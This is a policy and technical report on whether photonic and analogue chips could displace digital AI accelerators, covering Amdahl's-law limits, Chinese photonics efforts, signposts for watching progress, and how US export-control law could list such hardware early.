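Photonic and analogue chips speed up one kind of operation, and the rest of the program runs as before. Amdahl's law, a standard rule in computer engineering, gives the result:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original running time spent on work that the new hardware takes over, and s is how many times faster it does that work. Suppose matrix multiplication takes 90 per cent of the running time and photonic hardware cuts that time to zero. Then p/s is zero, and the whole program runs 1/0.1, or 10, times faster. If the photonic hardware is only ten times faster at matrix multiplication, the whole program runs about 5.3 times faster.

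Converting data lowers the possible speed-up further. AI models and their data sit in digital memory, so an analogue or photonic chip has to turn numbers into voltages or light and then turn the results back into numbers. If conversion takes 10 per cent of the original running time and work other than multiplication takes another 10 per cent, even instant multiplication yields a speed-up of only 1/(0.1 + 0.1), or 5.

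Meech, Tsoutsouras and Stanley-Marbell (2023), in *The Data Conversion Bottleneck in Analog Computing Accelerators*, estimated how much an optical accelerator could speed up 27 programs. They measured how much time each program spent on Fourier transforms and convolutions, two operations that optics does well, and calculated the speed-up if those operations and all data movement took no time. The median speed-up was 1.94 times, so in a typical program the two operations took just under half the time. Only two programs sped up more than tenfold, and both consisted entirely of one of the operations. Meech and colleagues think an accelerator needs roughly a tenfold improvement to succeed commercially. They also say that neural networks are a more promising target than most of the programs they tested.

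Optical multipliers would help with some AI workloads more than others. CSIS notes that matrix multiplication makes up over 90 per cent of the operations when a neural network runs, but it does not necessarily take up 90 per cent of the time. A language model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time, and when it serves a single user the chip has to read every weight from memory for each token. An H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes a second, and a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights occupies 140 billion bytes, so the limit is about 24 tokens a second. Patel and Singh observe that faster computation does not raise this limit. Even a perfect optical multiplier attached to the same memory would produce about 24 tokens a second. It would help more when a model reads a long prompt or answers many users at once, because the chip can then use each weight several times for each read from memory.

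No practical optical memory exists, so a photonic system for large models would still need fast electronic memory. Very few companies make high-bandwidth memory, and entry 3A090 already covers it. The United States and its allies would therefore keep some leverage over photonic systems even if photonic processors succeeded.

The converters may improve, but they are still far from efficient enough to deliver the energy savings predicted for optics. Anderson and colleagues had earlier predicted that optics could multiply with less than a hundred-thousandth of the energy that Nvidia's A100 uses. Meech and colleagues show that this would require converters that use 32 times less energy per bit than those Anderson and colleagues started from. They compared this goal with 96 published designs for digital-to-analogue converters and 647 for analogue-to-digital converters. For analogue-to-digital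 converters, the goal was more than ten times beyond the best existing combination of speed and power. Lower precision reduces the energy that conversion needs, but digital designers can also lower precision, and more easily.

The case against photonics is weaker for very large models. Optics with 2023 converters would save energy only on models with more than ten billion parameters, and many commercial models are now well above that size. Developers can also redesign a model to increase p, the share of its computation that optics can perform. Q.ANT's demonstration did this by replacing an attention layer with Fourier transforms, which its chip performs directly in light. If such models turned out to be as good as ordinary ones, Amdahl's limit would rise, for example from 10 when p is 90 per cent to 100 when p is 99 per cent. For now, the most likely result is a photonic or analogue co-processor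 that handles part of inference alongside digital chips. That would be the partial displacement described earlier, and training would change much less.

### China's photonic programmes

Chinese universities and companies work on most of these technologies but have put particular effort into photonics. Beijing began to fund alternative chip materials and designs in the late 2010s, before the 2022 controls, according to MERICS's *China positions itself to lead in future technologies like photonic chips*. Photonics is attractive partly because the chips are made with older machinery that is plentiful in China. The country is also strong in lasers and optical fibre, which use similar techniques.

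In June 2025 CHIPX, a photonics centre of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, announced that it had completed a production line for thin-film lithium niobate. Applying a voltage to this crystal changes how it transmits light, which makes it useful for fast optical components. The line can process 12,000 six-inch wafers a year, more than similar lines in Europe, but MERICS says it is still a research line.

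A six-inch wafer has room for at most 50 cores the size of Lightmatter's, so the line could produce up to 600,000 cores a year, enough for 150,000 four-core processors. Together they would match the performance of 10,000 to 20,000 H100s, based on the TPP counts given earlier for Lightmatter's processor. This rough estimate ignores faulty chips and the unusable edges of each wafer, and every processor would also need control electronics from another factory. At today's performance per core, the line could not replace the 879,000 advanced chips that the US government approved for China by May 2026 if China lost access to them.

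The most striking performance figures come from research chips:

- ACCEL, from Tsinghua University, combines optical and analogue electronic circuits. CSIS relays reports that SMIC made it on a 180-nanometre process, which is decades old, and that it was 3,000 times faster and 4 million times more energy-efficient than a leading graphics processor on certain vision tasks. ACCEL works directly on the light from an image and so avoids much of the conversion that a language model would need.
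- Meteor-1, from the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics, has a theoretical peak of 2,560 trillion operations a second, according to Macao News' *Chinese scientists are using optical computing to rival Nvidia's chips* (2025). That is more than an H100's 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations, but it assumes that the chip runs at 50 billion cycles a second. Converters would have to keep up with that rate, and Meyer and colleagues chose 2 to 4 billion samples a second for theirs because faster ones are less efficient.

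Lightelligence is a better guide to what customers will buy. Its shares rose 383 per cent on their first day of trading in Hong Kong, 28 April 2026, valuing the company at about HK$81.5 billion (Li, 2026, *Lightelligence jumps 383% on Hong Kong debut*). The listing raised HK$2.38 billion after costs, about 70 per cent of which will go into research and development over five years. Sales are still small. In the first half of 2026, the company's revenue was 60.7 million yuan from optical interconnects and 19.08 million, less than $3 million, from optical computing, according to 证券时报's *曦智科技上市后首份财报*. Both businesses had roughly quadrupled in a year, so optical computing's share of revenue rose only from 22 to 24 per cent.

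According to Lightelligence's *PACE® 2*, the company's current computing card performs 32 trillion operations a second in light, on 4-bit inputs, and another 32 trillion in ordinary electronics. Even if all 64 trillion counted at 8 bits, the card's TPP would be 512, about a thirtieth of an H100's. The next version, PACE 3, will have an optical table of 256 by 256 weights, four times as many as PACE 2. At PACE 2's clock speed, its optical part would perform about 130 trillion operations a second, roughly a fifteenth of the H100's 8-bit speed. 证券时报 reported in August that the company had sent the designs of PACE 3's optical and electronic chips to manufacturers and had received the optical chip back, but had not yet tested the full system.

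In June 2026 Lightelligence and Shanghai Jiao Tong University opened a joint laboratory for photonic computing chips, with funding from several city programmes. Its director, Zou Weiwen, called photonic computing an important route to breakthroughs in computing power. But Zou also said that researchers must overcome fundamental scientific challenges before the chips reach their theoretical performance, Jiang reports in *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab to power AI*. This caution carries more weight because Zou has reason to promote the field. One of the challenges, according to The Next Web's *China opens its first photonic computing lab* (2026), is the lack of mature software and algorithms that can use photonic hardware efficiently.

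### Could photonics let China overtake?

Some prominent Chinese economists have made much larger claims for photonic chips. In March 2023 Chen Wenling, of a government-backed think tank in Beijing, said that an advantage in photonic chips could allow China "to change lanes and overtake", meaning to pass a rival by switching to a new technology. Chen expected a photonic production line that year and chips more than 1,000 times better than silicon ones in speed and capacity. Yao Yang, an economist at Peking University, argued that photonic chips would eventually make electronic ones obsolete.

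CSIS disagreed with these claims in 2024. It judged that photonic chips were unlikely to replace electronic ones soon, that the two were better seen as complements, and that optical computing was possibly years or even decades away. But it thought China might be able to combine photonic parts with older electronics to match the most advanced chips on certain AI tasks, and it warned Washington not to assume that a lack of advanced machines would hold China back permanently.

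The results of 2025 and 2026 mostly support that judgement. The photonic processors with published measurements depend on digital control chips and electronic memory, and Q.ANT and Lightelligence both expect theirs to work alongside graphics processors. But CSIS's estimate of "decades away" now looks too long for optical computing in general, because photonic processors run standard neural networks with little loss of accuracy and Lightelligence sells them. The estimate may still be right for a photonic replacement for the H100.

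The partial route has also become more concrete, mainly through optical links. Lightelligence's LightSphere X system uses optical switches to connect 2,000 graphics processors in a commercial cluster, according to *曦智科技上半年收入同比增长284%* (高, 2026). The processors are all electronic, so the operator benefits from optical links without using photonic processors.

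## Signs that other hardware is becoming a serious alternative

A signpost is an observable event that should change one's estimate of how likely other hardware is to displace current AI chips. To be informative, the event must be much more likely to happen if displacement is coming than if it is not. Lightelligence's 2,000-processor cluster would be a poor signpost because all its processors are electronic.

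### Six signposts

The table lists six signposts in the order in which they usually appear. The order can vary: Lightelligence, for example, sold computing cards early.

| Signpost | Rough time before large-scale use | False alarms | Photonic and analogue computing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result on a full AI workload | 6 to 10 years | Very common | Small models only |
| Design kit at a commercial foundry | 4 to 8 years | Common | Kits exist, mainly for optical links |
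| Independent benchmark entry | 2 to 5 years | Several | None among the June training entries |
| Support in standard AI software | 2 to 4 years | Common | Suppliers' own tools |
| Repeat orders from a hyperscaler | 1 to 3 years | Rare, but first orders often lead nowhere | Pilots and research only |
| Volume purchases of specialised machines | 1 to 2 years | Hard to judge | Investment rising, for links |

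The times are rough judgements, because no other hardware has yet displaced digital CMOS. The graphics processor offers one comparison. In 2012 researchers won an image-recognition contest with a neural network trained on two Nvidia gaming cards. Nvidia's yearly data-centre revenue first exceeded its gaming revenue about ten years later, even though the company already had a foundry making its chips, customers and programming tools. The false-alarm ratings are also rough, because they are based on a handful of cases.

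### Results on full AI workloads

The first sign is a standard model of commercial size running on real hardware, with its accuracy and the whole system's energy use measured. Most photonic demonstrations are far smaller. *Photonic Spiking Graph Neural Network for Energy-Efficient Structured Data Processing* (2025) lists several chips that recognised handwritten digits with 86 to 96 per cent accuracy, while ordinary digital networks exceed 99 per cent on the same task.

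Lightmatter's processor came closer, since it ran image, language and game-playing models without retraining. Lightmatter called these models state-of-the-art, but *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025), a review of the field, identifies the language model as BERT-tiny, which has about 4.4 million parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters is about 16,000 times larger.

Many of the best performance figures are projections. *General-Purpose Photonic Computing Primitive for Contemporary Artificial Intelligence* (2026) projects 9.52 trillion operations a second per watt when the weights stay fixed, and 4.60 when both sets of numbers being multiplied keep changing, as they do in a language model's attention layers. Both figures exceed the H200's 2.8, but they assume "appropriate scaling" of the design. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing*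 (2025) warns that such estimates often assume ideal electronic interfaces. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (2026) therefore simulates the complete system, including converters and memory traffic, which is a fairer test than assessing the optical core alone but still can't replace a measurement.

Watchers also need to check figures against the original source. The review's text correctly gives the performance of Lightmatter's processor as 65.5 trillion operations a second on 78 watts, or about 0.84 trillion per watt. But its summary table lists 65.5 trillion per watt, which is 78 times too high and would make the processor look far more efficient than any graphics processor.

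Even a sound result can come many years before a product. Lightmatter presented a photonic test chip in 2020 and planned to sell a computing card the following year, but its business is now optical links.

### Foundry design kits

A process design kit is a foundry's library of tested components and layout rules. A kit lets outside companies design chips without first developing the manufacturing process, so it can open a technology to many designers. Foundries announce their kits, and customers often announce that they are using them.

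GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, launched a silicon photonics platform with a design kit in 2022. Its named partners included Lightmatter and PsiQuantum, but also Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco, which wanted optics for networks, so a general photonics kit is weak evidence of progress in optical computing. A kit would be much stronger evidence if it included components that only a processor needs, such as large grids of optical multipliers with guaranteed accuracy. For analogue chips, the equivalent would be memory cells that a foundry guarantees to hold many distinct levels, since cells for ordinary storage usually need only two.

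### Independent benchmarks

The main public comparison of AI hardware is MLPerf, a set of tests run by the industry group MLCommons. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, the training tests measure how long a system takes to train a model to a fixed level of quality. For an optical chip, this is far more useful than a peak speed, because that time includes data conversion, memory access and every step that the optics cannot perform.

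Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) explains that entries are also labelled by maturity: research hardware, systems that will soon be on sale, and systems that customers can already buy or rent. In the "closed" division everyone must run the same model, while the "open" division allows changes. Q.ANT's language model, in which Fourier transforms replace an attention layer, would presumably belong in the open division, where results are harder to compare. MLPerf publishes no prices. Power measurements are optional, but a photonic entry would need them to support the main claim for the technology.

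None of the 24 organisations that MLCommons named in its June 2026 training round sells photonic or analogue processors. A record 30 organisations took part in September's inference round, and Rißka's coverage of it, *MLPerf Inference v6.1*, is about chips from AMD, Intel and Nvidia. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, which Koparkar (2026) wrote for Nvidia, reports that the company's platform was the only one with results on every test in November's training round.

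Whether a company enters a chip in MLPerf shows little by itself about whether the chip is a serious alternative. Google uses its own chips on a very large scale, but taekim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* notes that it did not enter its current AI chip in the inference round of April 2026. The start-up Untether AI, which placed digital arithmetic units next to memory to save energy, closed in 2025, the year after its first entry. That entry, in August 2024, included both speed and power results, according to insideHPC's *Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Google Debut Chips in MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2024).

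The performance that new hardware has to match is also rising quickly. Rißka reports that inference results were about 5.7 times higher than a year earlier. Some of this increase comes from larger systems and higher power. For example, Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chip is up to 2.5 or 3.7 times faster than its predecessor, depending on the test, but it is rated at 2,300 watts instead of 1,400, so the gain per watt is about 1.5 or 2.3 times.

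### Support in standard AI software

Most developers write AI models in a framework such as PyTorch, which translates their code into instructions for the chip. Support for a new processor can mean that the processor's makers wrote their own connection to PyTorch, as Lightmatter did and as Meyer and colleagues did for a processor with only nine inputs. It can also mean that the framework's maintainers accept the code into the main project, test it with each release and fix it when it breaks. Intel's code for its Xeon processors goes into the main project, so customers get the improvements on machines they already own.

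Suppliers' own programming tools cost little to produce and are weak evidence of demand. In September 2026, Q.ANT released an open-source development kit with C and Python interfaces and a simulator for programmers without photonic hardware, according to Photonics Online. If a project is open source, outsiders can track its adoption by counting contributors from other companies, bug reports from paying users, and models that run without the supplier's help.

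### Orders from hyperscalers and purchases of machines

A hyperscaler's repeat order is the strongest of the first five signposts, because the buyer has tested the hardware on its own workloads, knows what its existing chips cost to run, and has decided to buy more. Signs of such orders include a cloud service on general sale, a large customer listed in a supplier's accounts, and a second order much bigger than the first.

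First orders are a less reliable sign. Graphcore, a British company, made digital AI chips of an unusual design. The chips supported PyTorch, had MLPerf entries and were available on Microsoft's cloud from 2019. Graphcore's revenue in 2022 was $2.7 million, and SoftBank bought the company in 2024. It failed to win a large market even though its chips were ordinary CMOS made by TSMC, so a photonic company with the same achievements would deserve at least as much caution.

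Photonic computing has not reached even that point. In 2025 the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich switched on a photonic co-processor from Q.ANT. *German Supercomputing Center Deploys World's First Photonic AI Processor*, in Optics and Photonics News, called this a world first for high-performance computing. But a French supercomputing centre had already installed a photonic co-processor from LightOn in a pilot project around the end of 2021, and LightOn now sells language-model software. Q.ANT also has a pilot with the European hosting company IONOS. Microsoft is so far only doing research. Its staff worked with the bank Barclays on the machine described in *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025).

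A hyperscaler that designs its own hardware could deploy it without most of the public signs appearing first. Google announced its first AI chip in 2016, after using it in its data centres for more than a year.

The last sign is bulk buying of machines that the new hardware needs but ordinary chip lines do not, such as equipment for bonding thin crystal films to wafers or for testing optical chips in large numbers. Factories order these machines a year or two before output rises, and the orders can show up in equipment makers' accounts, customs data and public tenders. But makers of optical links need much of the same equipment, so anyone tracking these orders has to find out what the factory's customers intend to build.

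### Why optical links say little about optical computing

Optical links have already passed the later signposts. In November 2026 the cloud company Lambda announced that Nvidia's optical switches were connecting more than 10,000 graphics processors at its site in Quebec (Rojas 2026, *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*). TSMC makes optical parts for these switches. Tom's Hardware's *How optical interconnects and silicon photonics emerged as AI's next hot commodity* reports that Nvidia has committed $4 billion to suppliers of optical parts such as Coherent. Companies are turning to optical links because copper links without amplification become impractical beyond a metre or two as data rates approach 200 billion bits a second per lane.

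These purchases would make sense whether or not other hardware was going to replace digital chips, because they are meant to make large clusters of those chips work better. For instance, the British start-up Oriole Networks is supplying what it calls a purely photonic network for a publicly funded test laboratory, but the processors are AMD's (SiliconANGLE, *Oriole Networks deploys photonic AI network in first commercial rollout with AMD*, 2026).

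Optical links are also technically easier to make than optical processors, so a factory that makes excellent links has not shown that it can make accurate processors. A link's receiver typically has to distinguish only two or four levels of brightness, and digital error correction repairs occasional mistakes. An optical multiplier accurate to 8 bits has to distinguish 256 levels, and its errors affect the result directly.

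Large sales of optical links pay for better lasers, packaging and test equipment, and they train engineers, all of which could make photonic processors cheaper later. But links also draw companies away from photonic computing. Lightmatter's new products of October 2026 were optical links, laser modules, a switch and a server for connecting processors (Lightmatter, 2026). *Salience Labs Wants To Scale Up AI With Silicon Photonics Optical Switch* (Prickett Morgan, 2026) describes how Salience Labs, which started out to build photonic AI processors, now offers an optical switch. These companies know the difficulties of photonic computing better than most outsiders, so their change of direction is mild evidence that photonic processors will not displace current AI chips soon.

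### How much a sign should change the estimate

An example with invented numbers shows how a sign should change the estimated probability of displacement. Suppose displacement happens in 200 of 10,000 possible futures, a prior probability of 2 per cent. The sign appears in half of the futures with displacement and a tenth of those without, so it is five times as likely if displacement is coming. It therefore appears in 100 futures with displacement and 980 without, and anyone who sees it should raise the estimate to 100/1,080, or about 9 per cent.

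Now suppose that a second sign appears in 50 per cent of the futures with displacement and 5 per cent of the others, which makes it ten times likelier if displacement is coming. If the two signs are independent within each group, both appear in 50 futures with displacement and 49 without. The estimate rises to about 50 per cent. The same result follows from multiplying odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × 5 × 10 = (2/98) × 50 ≈ 1.02

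This multiplication is wrong when one sign helps to cause the other, or when both have the same cause. Suppose one sign is a good laboratory result and the other is a cloud company's trial of the same chip, and that such trials never happen without a good result. The trial appears in 100 futures with displacement and 490 without, and the good result appears in all of them. The probability of displacement after seeing both signs is therefore 100/590, or about 17 per cent, the same as after seeing the trial alone. Multiplying the two ratios would count the laboratory result twice and give 50 per cent.

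The correct second ratio is how much more likely the trial is *given that the laboratory result has already happened*. Here that ratio is only 2, since the trial follows in all 100 cases with displacement and in half of the 980 without. Q.ANT's supercomputer installation, development kit, IONOS pilot and language-model demonstration should likewise count as closer to one sign than to four, because they all come from one company promoting one line of processors. A wave of investment can also produce papers, design kits and start-ups together.

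In the same example, suppose optical links spread in 95 per cent of the futures with displacement and 90 per cent of the others. Seeing them spread would raise the estimate from 2 per cent to only 2.1 per cent.

### Who could do the watching

Several organisations already publish part of what a watcher would need.

- BIS has technical advisory committees of specialists, mostly from industry and universities, who advise on control lists. They announce their meetings and hold some sessions in public, but discuss proprietary and classified matters behind closed doors.
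- DARPA, the US military's research agency, publishes calls for proposals, often with numerical targets. It has funded optical links through a programme called PIPES and in-memory computing through another called OPTIMA.
- The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, whose 2016 edition BIS uses to define advanced nodes, also covers devices beyond CMOS.
- CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory maps clusters of research papers and shows which topics are growing and which countries lead in them.

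Each of these sources has a weakness. Committee members may work for companies that new controls would affect. A roadmap reflects what its contributors can agree on, and many of them work with existing technology. Paper counts help mainly with the first signpost, and they can rise simply because funding has risen.

A more direct method would be to test the hardware. A national laboratory could rent time on Q.ANT's processor or buy a Lightelligence card, run standard models and measure the power drawn at the socket. The laboratory that Oriole is supplying, a £50 million project of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, might be suitable, since it aims to find ways round bottlenecks in large AI workloads. A few tests a year would cost little and would replace suppliers' own figures with ones that can be compared.

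### What a closed Chinese supply chain would hide

Chinese progress is partly visible because universities publish papers and Lightelligence has to report its sales figures to investors in Hong Kong. The later signs are easier to hide. A state-backed cloud company could order chips without announcing it, test them privately and run them with its own software. If the factory making the chips bought its machines from Chinese suppliers, the purchases would not appear in foreign customs data or foreign equipment makers' accounts.

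Outsiders may not learn of a new chip technology until well after it is in use. They learned of SMIC's 7-nanometre process in 2022, when the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a chip from a bitcoin-mining machine, about a year after the product had begun to ship. Analysts could do this only because the machines were on sale, and they could not easily obtain a processor that stayed inside Chinese data centres.

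The United States is the biggest customer for China's photonics hardware, so American engineers can learn something about Chinese manufacturing from imported optical parts. They may learn less if the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, bans imports of new Chinese models of optical transceivers, the modules at the ends of a fibre link. Tom's Hardware reported in August that the commission was drafting such a ban.

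Secrecy also makes the absence of a sign weaker evidence. In the example above, if nobody sees the first sign and watchers would certainly have noticed it had it occurred, the estimate should fall from 2 per cent to about 1.1. If secrecy would hide the sign half the time, the estimate should fall only to about 1.6. The absence of Chinese photonic processors from public benchmarks therefore deserves less weight than the absence of American or European ones.

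### Whether AI-assisted chip design shortens the warning time

AI tools can speed up parts of chip design, but there is little published evidence that they bring chips to market sooner. In 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that their system could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, work that had taken engineers months. Academic researchers who tested a public version in 2023 found that older methods often did as well or better, though Google disputed the fairness of the test. Even if Google is right, its system sped up only one stage of designing digital chips, and the design tools for photonic chips are far less mature.

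Manufacturing and testing also take time. Lightelligence had finished its PACE 3 design, but the design still awaited a full test in August 2026. AI may be more likely to save time on software, because programmers can write and check code on a simulator such as Q.ANT's before they have the hardware. Makers of digital chips would benefit too. The performance of Intel's four-card test system rose by up to 36 per cent between two rounds of MLPerf with the same hardware. If AI made such tuning faster, newcomers would have to meet a higher standard.

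If AI shortens the warning, it will probably first shorten the time between a laboratory result and a working product. The time between a large order and large-scale production depends more on machines and factories, so the last two signposts should keep more of their lead time, which is only one to three years to begin with.

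## How US law can control a technology before it reaches the market

Even several years' warning would help little if BIS could not write a control in that time. Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main legal tool for technologies that BIS's control lists do not yet cover. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) explained that the law in effect requires BIS to lead a government-wide search for "emerging" and "foundational" technologies that are essential to national security, and to add them to the export rules.

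### The steps in the statute

Section 1758, now part of the U.S. Code, sets out the following steps:

1. The President leads a standing process in which the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, among others, identify technologies. A technology qualifies if it is essential to national security and does not already belong to another legal class of critical technology, such as weapons or nuclear equipment. Officials must draw on public information, intelligence, foreign investment cases and the advice of BIS's technical committees.
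2. They must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control might affect its development in the United States, and how well a control would stop it from spreading abroad.
3. The public receives notice and has a period in which to comment.
4. The Commerce Secretary sets the level of control, taking into account who might use the technology and for what. At a minimum, exporters need a licence for any country under a US embargo, including an arms embargo, and therefore for China.
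5. The Secretary of State proposes the technology to the relevant international export control group. If the group has not adopted it after three years, US officials may decide whether national security justifies keeping the control without other countries.

The minimum licence requirement has large gaps. Commerce does not have to require a licence when an American company sells a finished product that it generally offers to its customers, or when the company buys manufacturing services from a foreign firm that gains no other right to use the technology. Unless BIS chose to be stricter, an American photonics company could sell finished computing cards to China and send its designs to a foreign foundry without a licence.

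Section 1758 also lets Commerce act much faster by imposing interim controls, for instance by informing a single company that it needs a licence. The section also requires BIS's emerging technology committee to identify technologies that may develop over the next five or ten years, which matches the warning time for the earliest signposts. For the committee's June 2026 meeting, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) scheduled about 15 minutes of open session and up to six and a half hours of closed session.

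### Fourteen categories, few listings

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began in November 2018 by requesting public comment in its *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018). Companies had expected a list of specific technologies, according to Jones Day's *The Emerging List of "Emerging and Foundational Technologies"* (2018), but BIS published 14 broad categories, from biotechnology and robotics to hypersonic flight. Several concerned computing, with examples including "AI chipsets", quantum computing and "memory-centric logic", which could describe analogue in-memory chips. The examples did not include photonic computing. BIS also asked how mature a technology should be before the government considers controlling it, and has since dealt with that question case by case.

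BIS did not control AI chips until October 2022, almost four years later, and it did so in a separate rule. In the meantime, it used Section 1758 to add narrow items to its control list, many of which other governments had already agreed to control. In October 2020, for example, it added software for designing EUV masks (the patterned plates used in EUV lithography) and technology for finishing wafers for 5-nanometre chips.

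The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it, criticized the slow pace. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place* reported that the commission said Commerce had failed to carry out the 2018 law, because it was supposed to list emerging and foundational technologies and had mainly asked for comments. The criticism was partly unfair, because BIS had listed individual technologies by then. But BIS later conceded that part of the process had caused delay.

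The delay came from trying to sort technologies into "emerging" and "foundational" ones. The Act defines neither term and does not require BIS to treat them differently. In May 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* (2022), a proposal to control four marine toxins, dropped the distinction and adopted the single label "Section 1758 technologies". The toxins were hard to classify because they occur in nature, but new methods of making and purifying them are emerging. A technology can also be hard to classify when one company is already producing it and making small improvements while every other company is still developing it. Photonic computing would have raised the same difficulty, since Lightelligence already sells cards and most of its competitors have only prototypes.

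### The August 2022 controls

Three months later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed four technologies that members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods, had agreed to control in December 2021. Its rule, *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022), is the best available test of whether the process can define a technology that has no settled product.

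Two of the four were materials, gallium oxide and diamond, in the form of base layers for electronic devices. BIS expected devices made from them to withstand higher voltages or temperatures than those made from gallium nitride and silicon carbide, the leading materials for high-power and microwave devices. Both materials were easy to define because BIS could name them and add them to entries that already covered the older materials.

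The third was software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors. The gate is the electrode that switches a transistor on and off. In these transistors it completely surrounds the channel, which gives better control of the current and is important for chips at 3 nanometres and below. The software was much harder to define because the same program may handle several kinds of transistor. BIS limited the entry to software "specially designed" for gate-all-around circuits, but admitted that it could be difficult to establish whether a particular program met that test, partly because the details might be trade secrets. It asked the industry which features made software especially suitable for such circuits, and delayed the control by 60 days.

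The fourth, pressure gain combustion, burns fuel in a way that raises the pressure inside an engine, whereas a conventional gas turbine loses some pressure. It could improve the efficiency of gas turbines by more than 10 per cent. BIS had found no production engine that used it, but still controlled the know-how for developing and producing the combustors. It could do this because it defined the technology by a physical effect, not by any product.

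### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has added little to its emerging-technology listings since January 2025. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a relatively inactive period, with high staff turnover and a long government shutdown. The closest thing to new emerging-technology listings came in January 2025, when BIS created two entries for biotechnology equipment, one for advanced flow cytometers, which analyse cells one at a time, and one for certain mass spectrometers. A year later, BIS loosened controls on some civil drones. It justified part of the change by noting that foreign suppliers widely offered drones that can fly for less than an hour.

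BIS is also working on a broader update to its Section 1758 controls. In September 2025 it planned to propose changes that December, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), but it missed that date. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026) reported that the White House received an interim final rule from BIS, called "Critical Technologies Controls", for review on 4 June 2026. An interim final rule can take effect before the public comments. The government's published description does not list any technologies, so it is unclear whether the rule covers new computing hardware. BIS does not appear to have published the rule by early December 2026.

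### The link to foreign investment review

A listing also affects who can invest in a company. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, can review foreign investments and recommend that the President block them. Most filings are voluntary, but some are mandatory if the American company works with "critical technologies", which include every Section 1758 technology. The August 2022 controls therefore widened the range of deals that parties had to report, as Cleary Trade Watch's *New Export Controls on Semiconductor and Gas Turbine Engine Technologies* (2022) pointed out.

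The parties to an investment must generally file at least 30 days before completing the deal if the company would need a licence to export its technology to the investor and the investor would gain control, a board seat or access to technical information. This applies even if the company has never exported anything and has no product to sell. For a technology still in development, the filing requirement can matter more than the export licence, because a foreign investor could otherwise learn how a photonic processor works years before anyone could buy one.

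BIS can also produce this effect without Section 1758. Technologies that it controls under international agreements or for reasons of regional stability, including the AI chips in entry 3A090, are critical technologies too. If BIS added photonic processors to 3A090, their American makers would come under the same filing rules. Neither route would affect investment in Lightelligence or other companies in China.

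### Defining a processor that nobody sells yet

The combustion entry suggests that BIS could define photonic computing by what happens inside the chip, for instance as an integrated circuit that multiplies and adds numbers using light. That would exclude optical links, but the details would still be difficult to get right. If the definition required adjustable weights, it could miss a chip built only for Fourier transforms, the operation that Q.ANT used in place of an attention layer. Without a performance threshold, it would cover even the smallest laboratory chip.

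A high threshold would leave every present photonic processor uncontrolled, but it could still restrict work on future ones, because control-list entries for goods usually extend to the know-how for developing and producing them. When BIS proposed to list the four toxins, it noted that an existing entry would automatically cover the technology for making them. Similarly, an American start-up designing a photonic chip meant to exceed the threshold could need a licence to share its plans with a Chinese partner long before the chip worked. It might also need one to show them to a Chinese engineer in its own office, since US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country.

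### How long a listing takes

| Technology | Starting point | Control in force | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium oxide, diamond and pressure gain combustion | Wassenaar decision, December 2021 | August 2022 | 8 |
| Gate-all-around design software | Wassenaar decision, December 2021 | October 2022 | 10 |
| Four marine toxins | BIS proposal, May 2022 | January 2023 | 8 |
| "Critical technologies" update | BIS agenda, September 2025 | Apparently not by early December 2026 | 15 so far |

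The date for the toxins comes from the final rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (2023). All these periods exclude the time officials first spent noticing the technology, agreeing that it mattered and drafting a definition.

If this earlier work takes a year, a listing would take about 20 months in all. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would probably finish in time if it started when a photonic processor first appeared in an independent benchmark, two to five years before large-scale use, but it might not if it waited for a hyperscaler's repeat order, one to three years before. An international agreement would take longer. Wassenaar decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so the three years that the law allows for a group to adopt a proposal could easily pass without a decision. Until the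 group agreed, foreign suppliers could sell what American companies could not. The United States accepted this risk in September 2024, when BIS listed quantum and other technologies before the relevant group had adopted them.

BIS can act much faster. Three of the four controls of August 2022 took effect on the day of publication, and BIS asked for comments only on the fourth. An order to a single company is faster still. ArentFox Schiff's *As the (Customs and Trade) World Turns* (2026) reports that Anthropic took two AI models offline after a BIS export directive, and that Commerce fully reversed its position a few weeks later. The directive may not have relied on Section 1758, but it shows how fast company-specific orders can work and the risk of issuing one by mistake.

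### Objections to early listing

Companies and researchers object that the government may control a technology before understanding it. In September 2022 BIS asked for comments on automated peptide synthesisers, machines that assemble short chains of amino acids, because it feared someone could use them to make toxins. It received five comments. One commenter said that making toxins this way was not viable, with the minor exception of conotoxins, the venoms of cone snails, according to the National Law Review. A control on photonic processors could be a similar misjudgement if they never became useful for large AI models.

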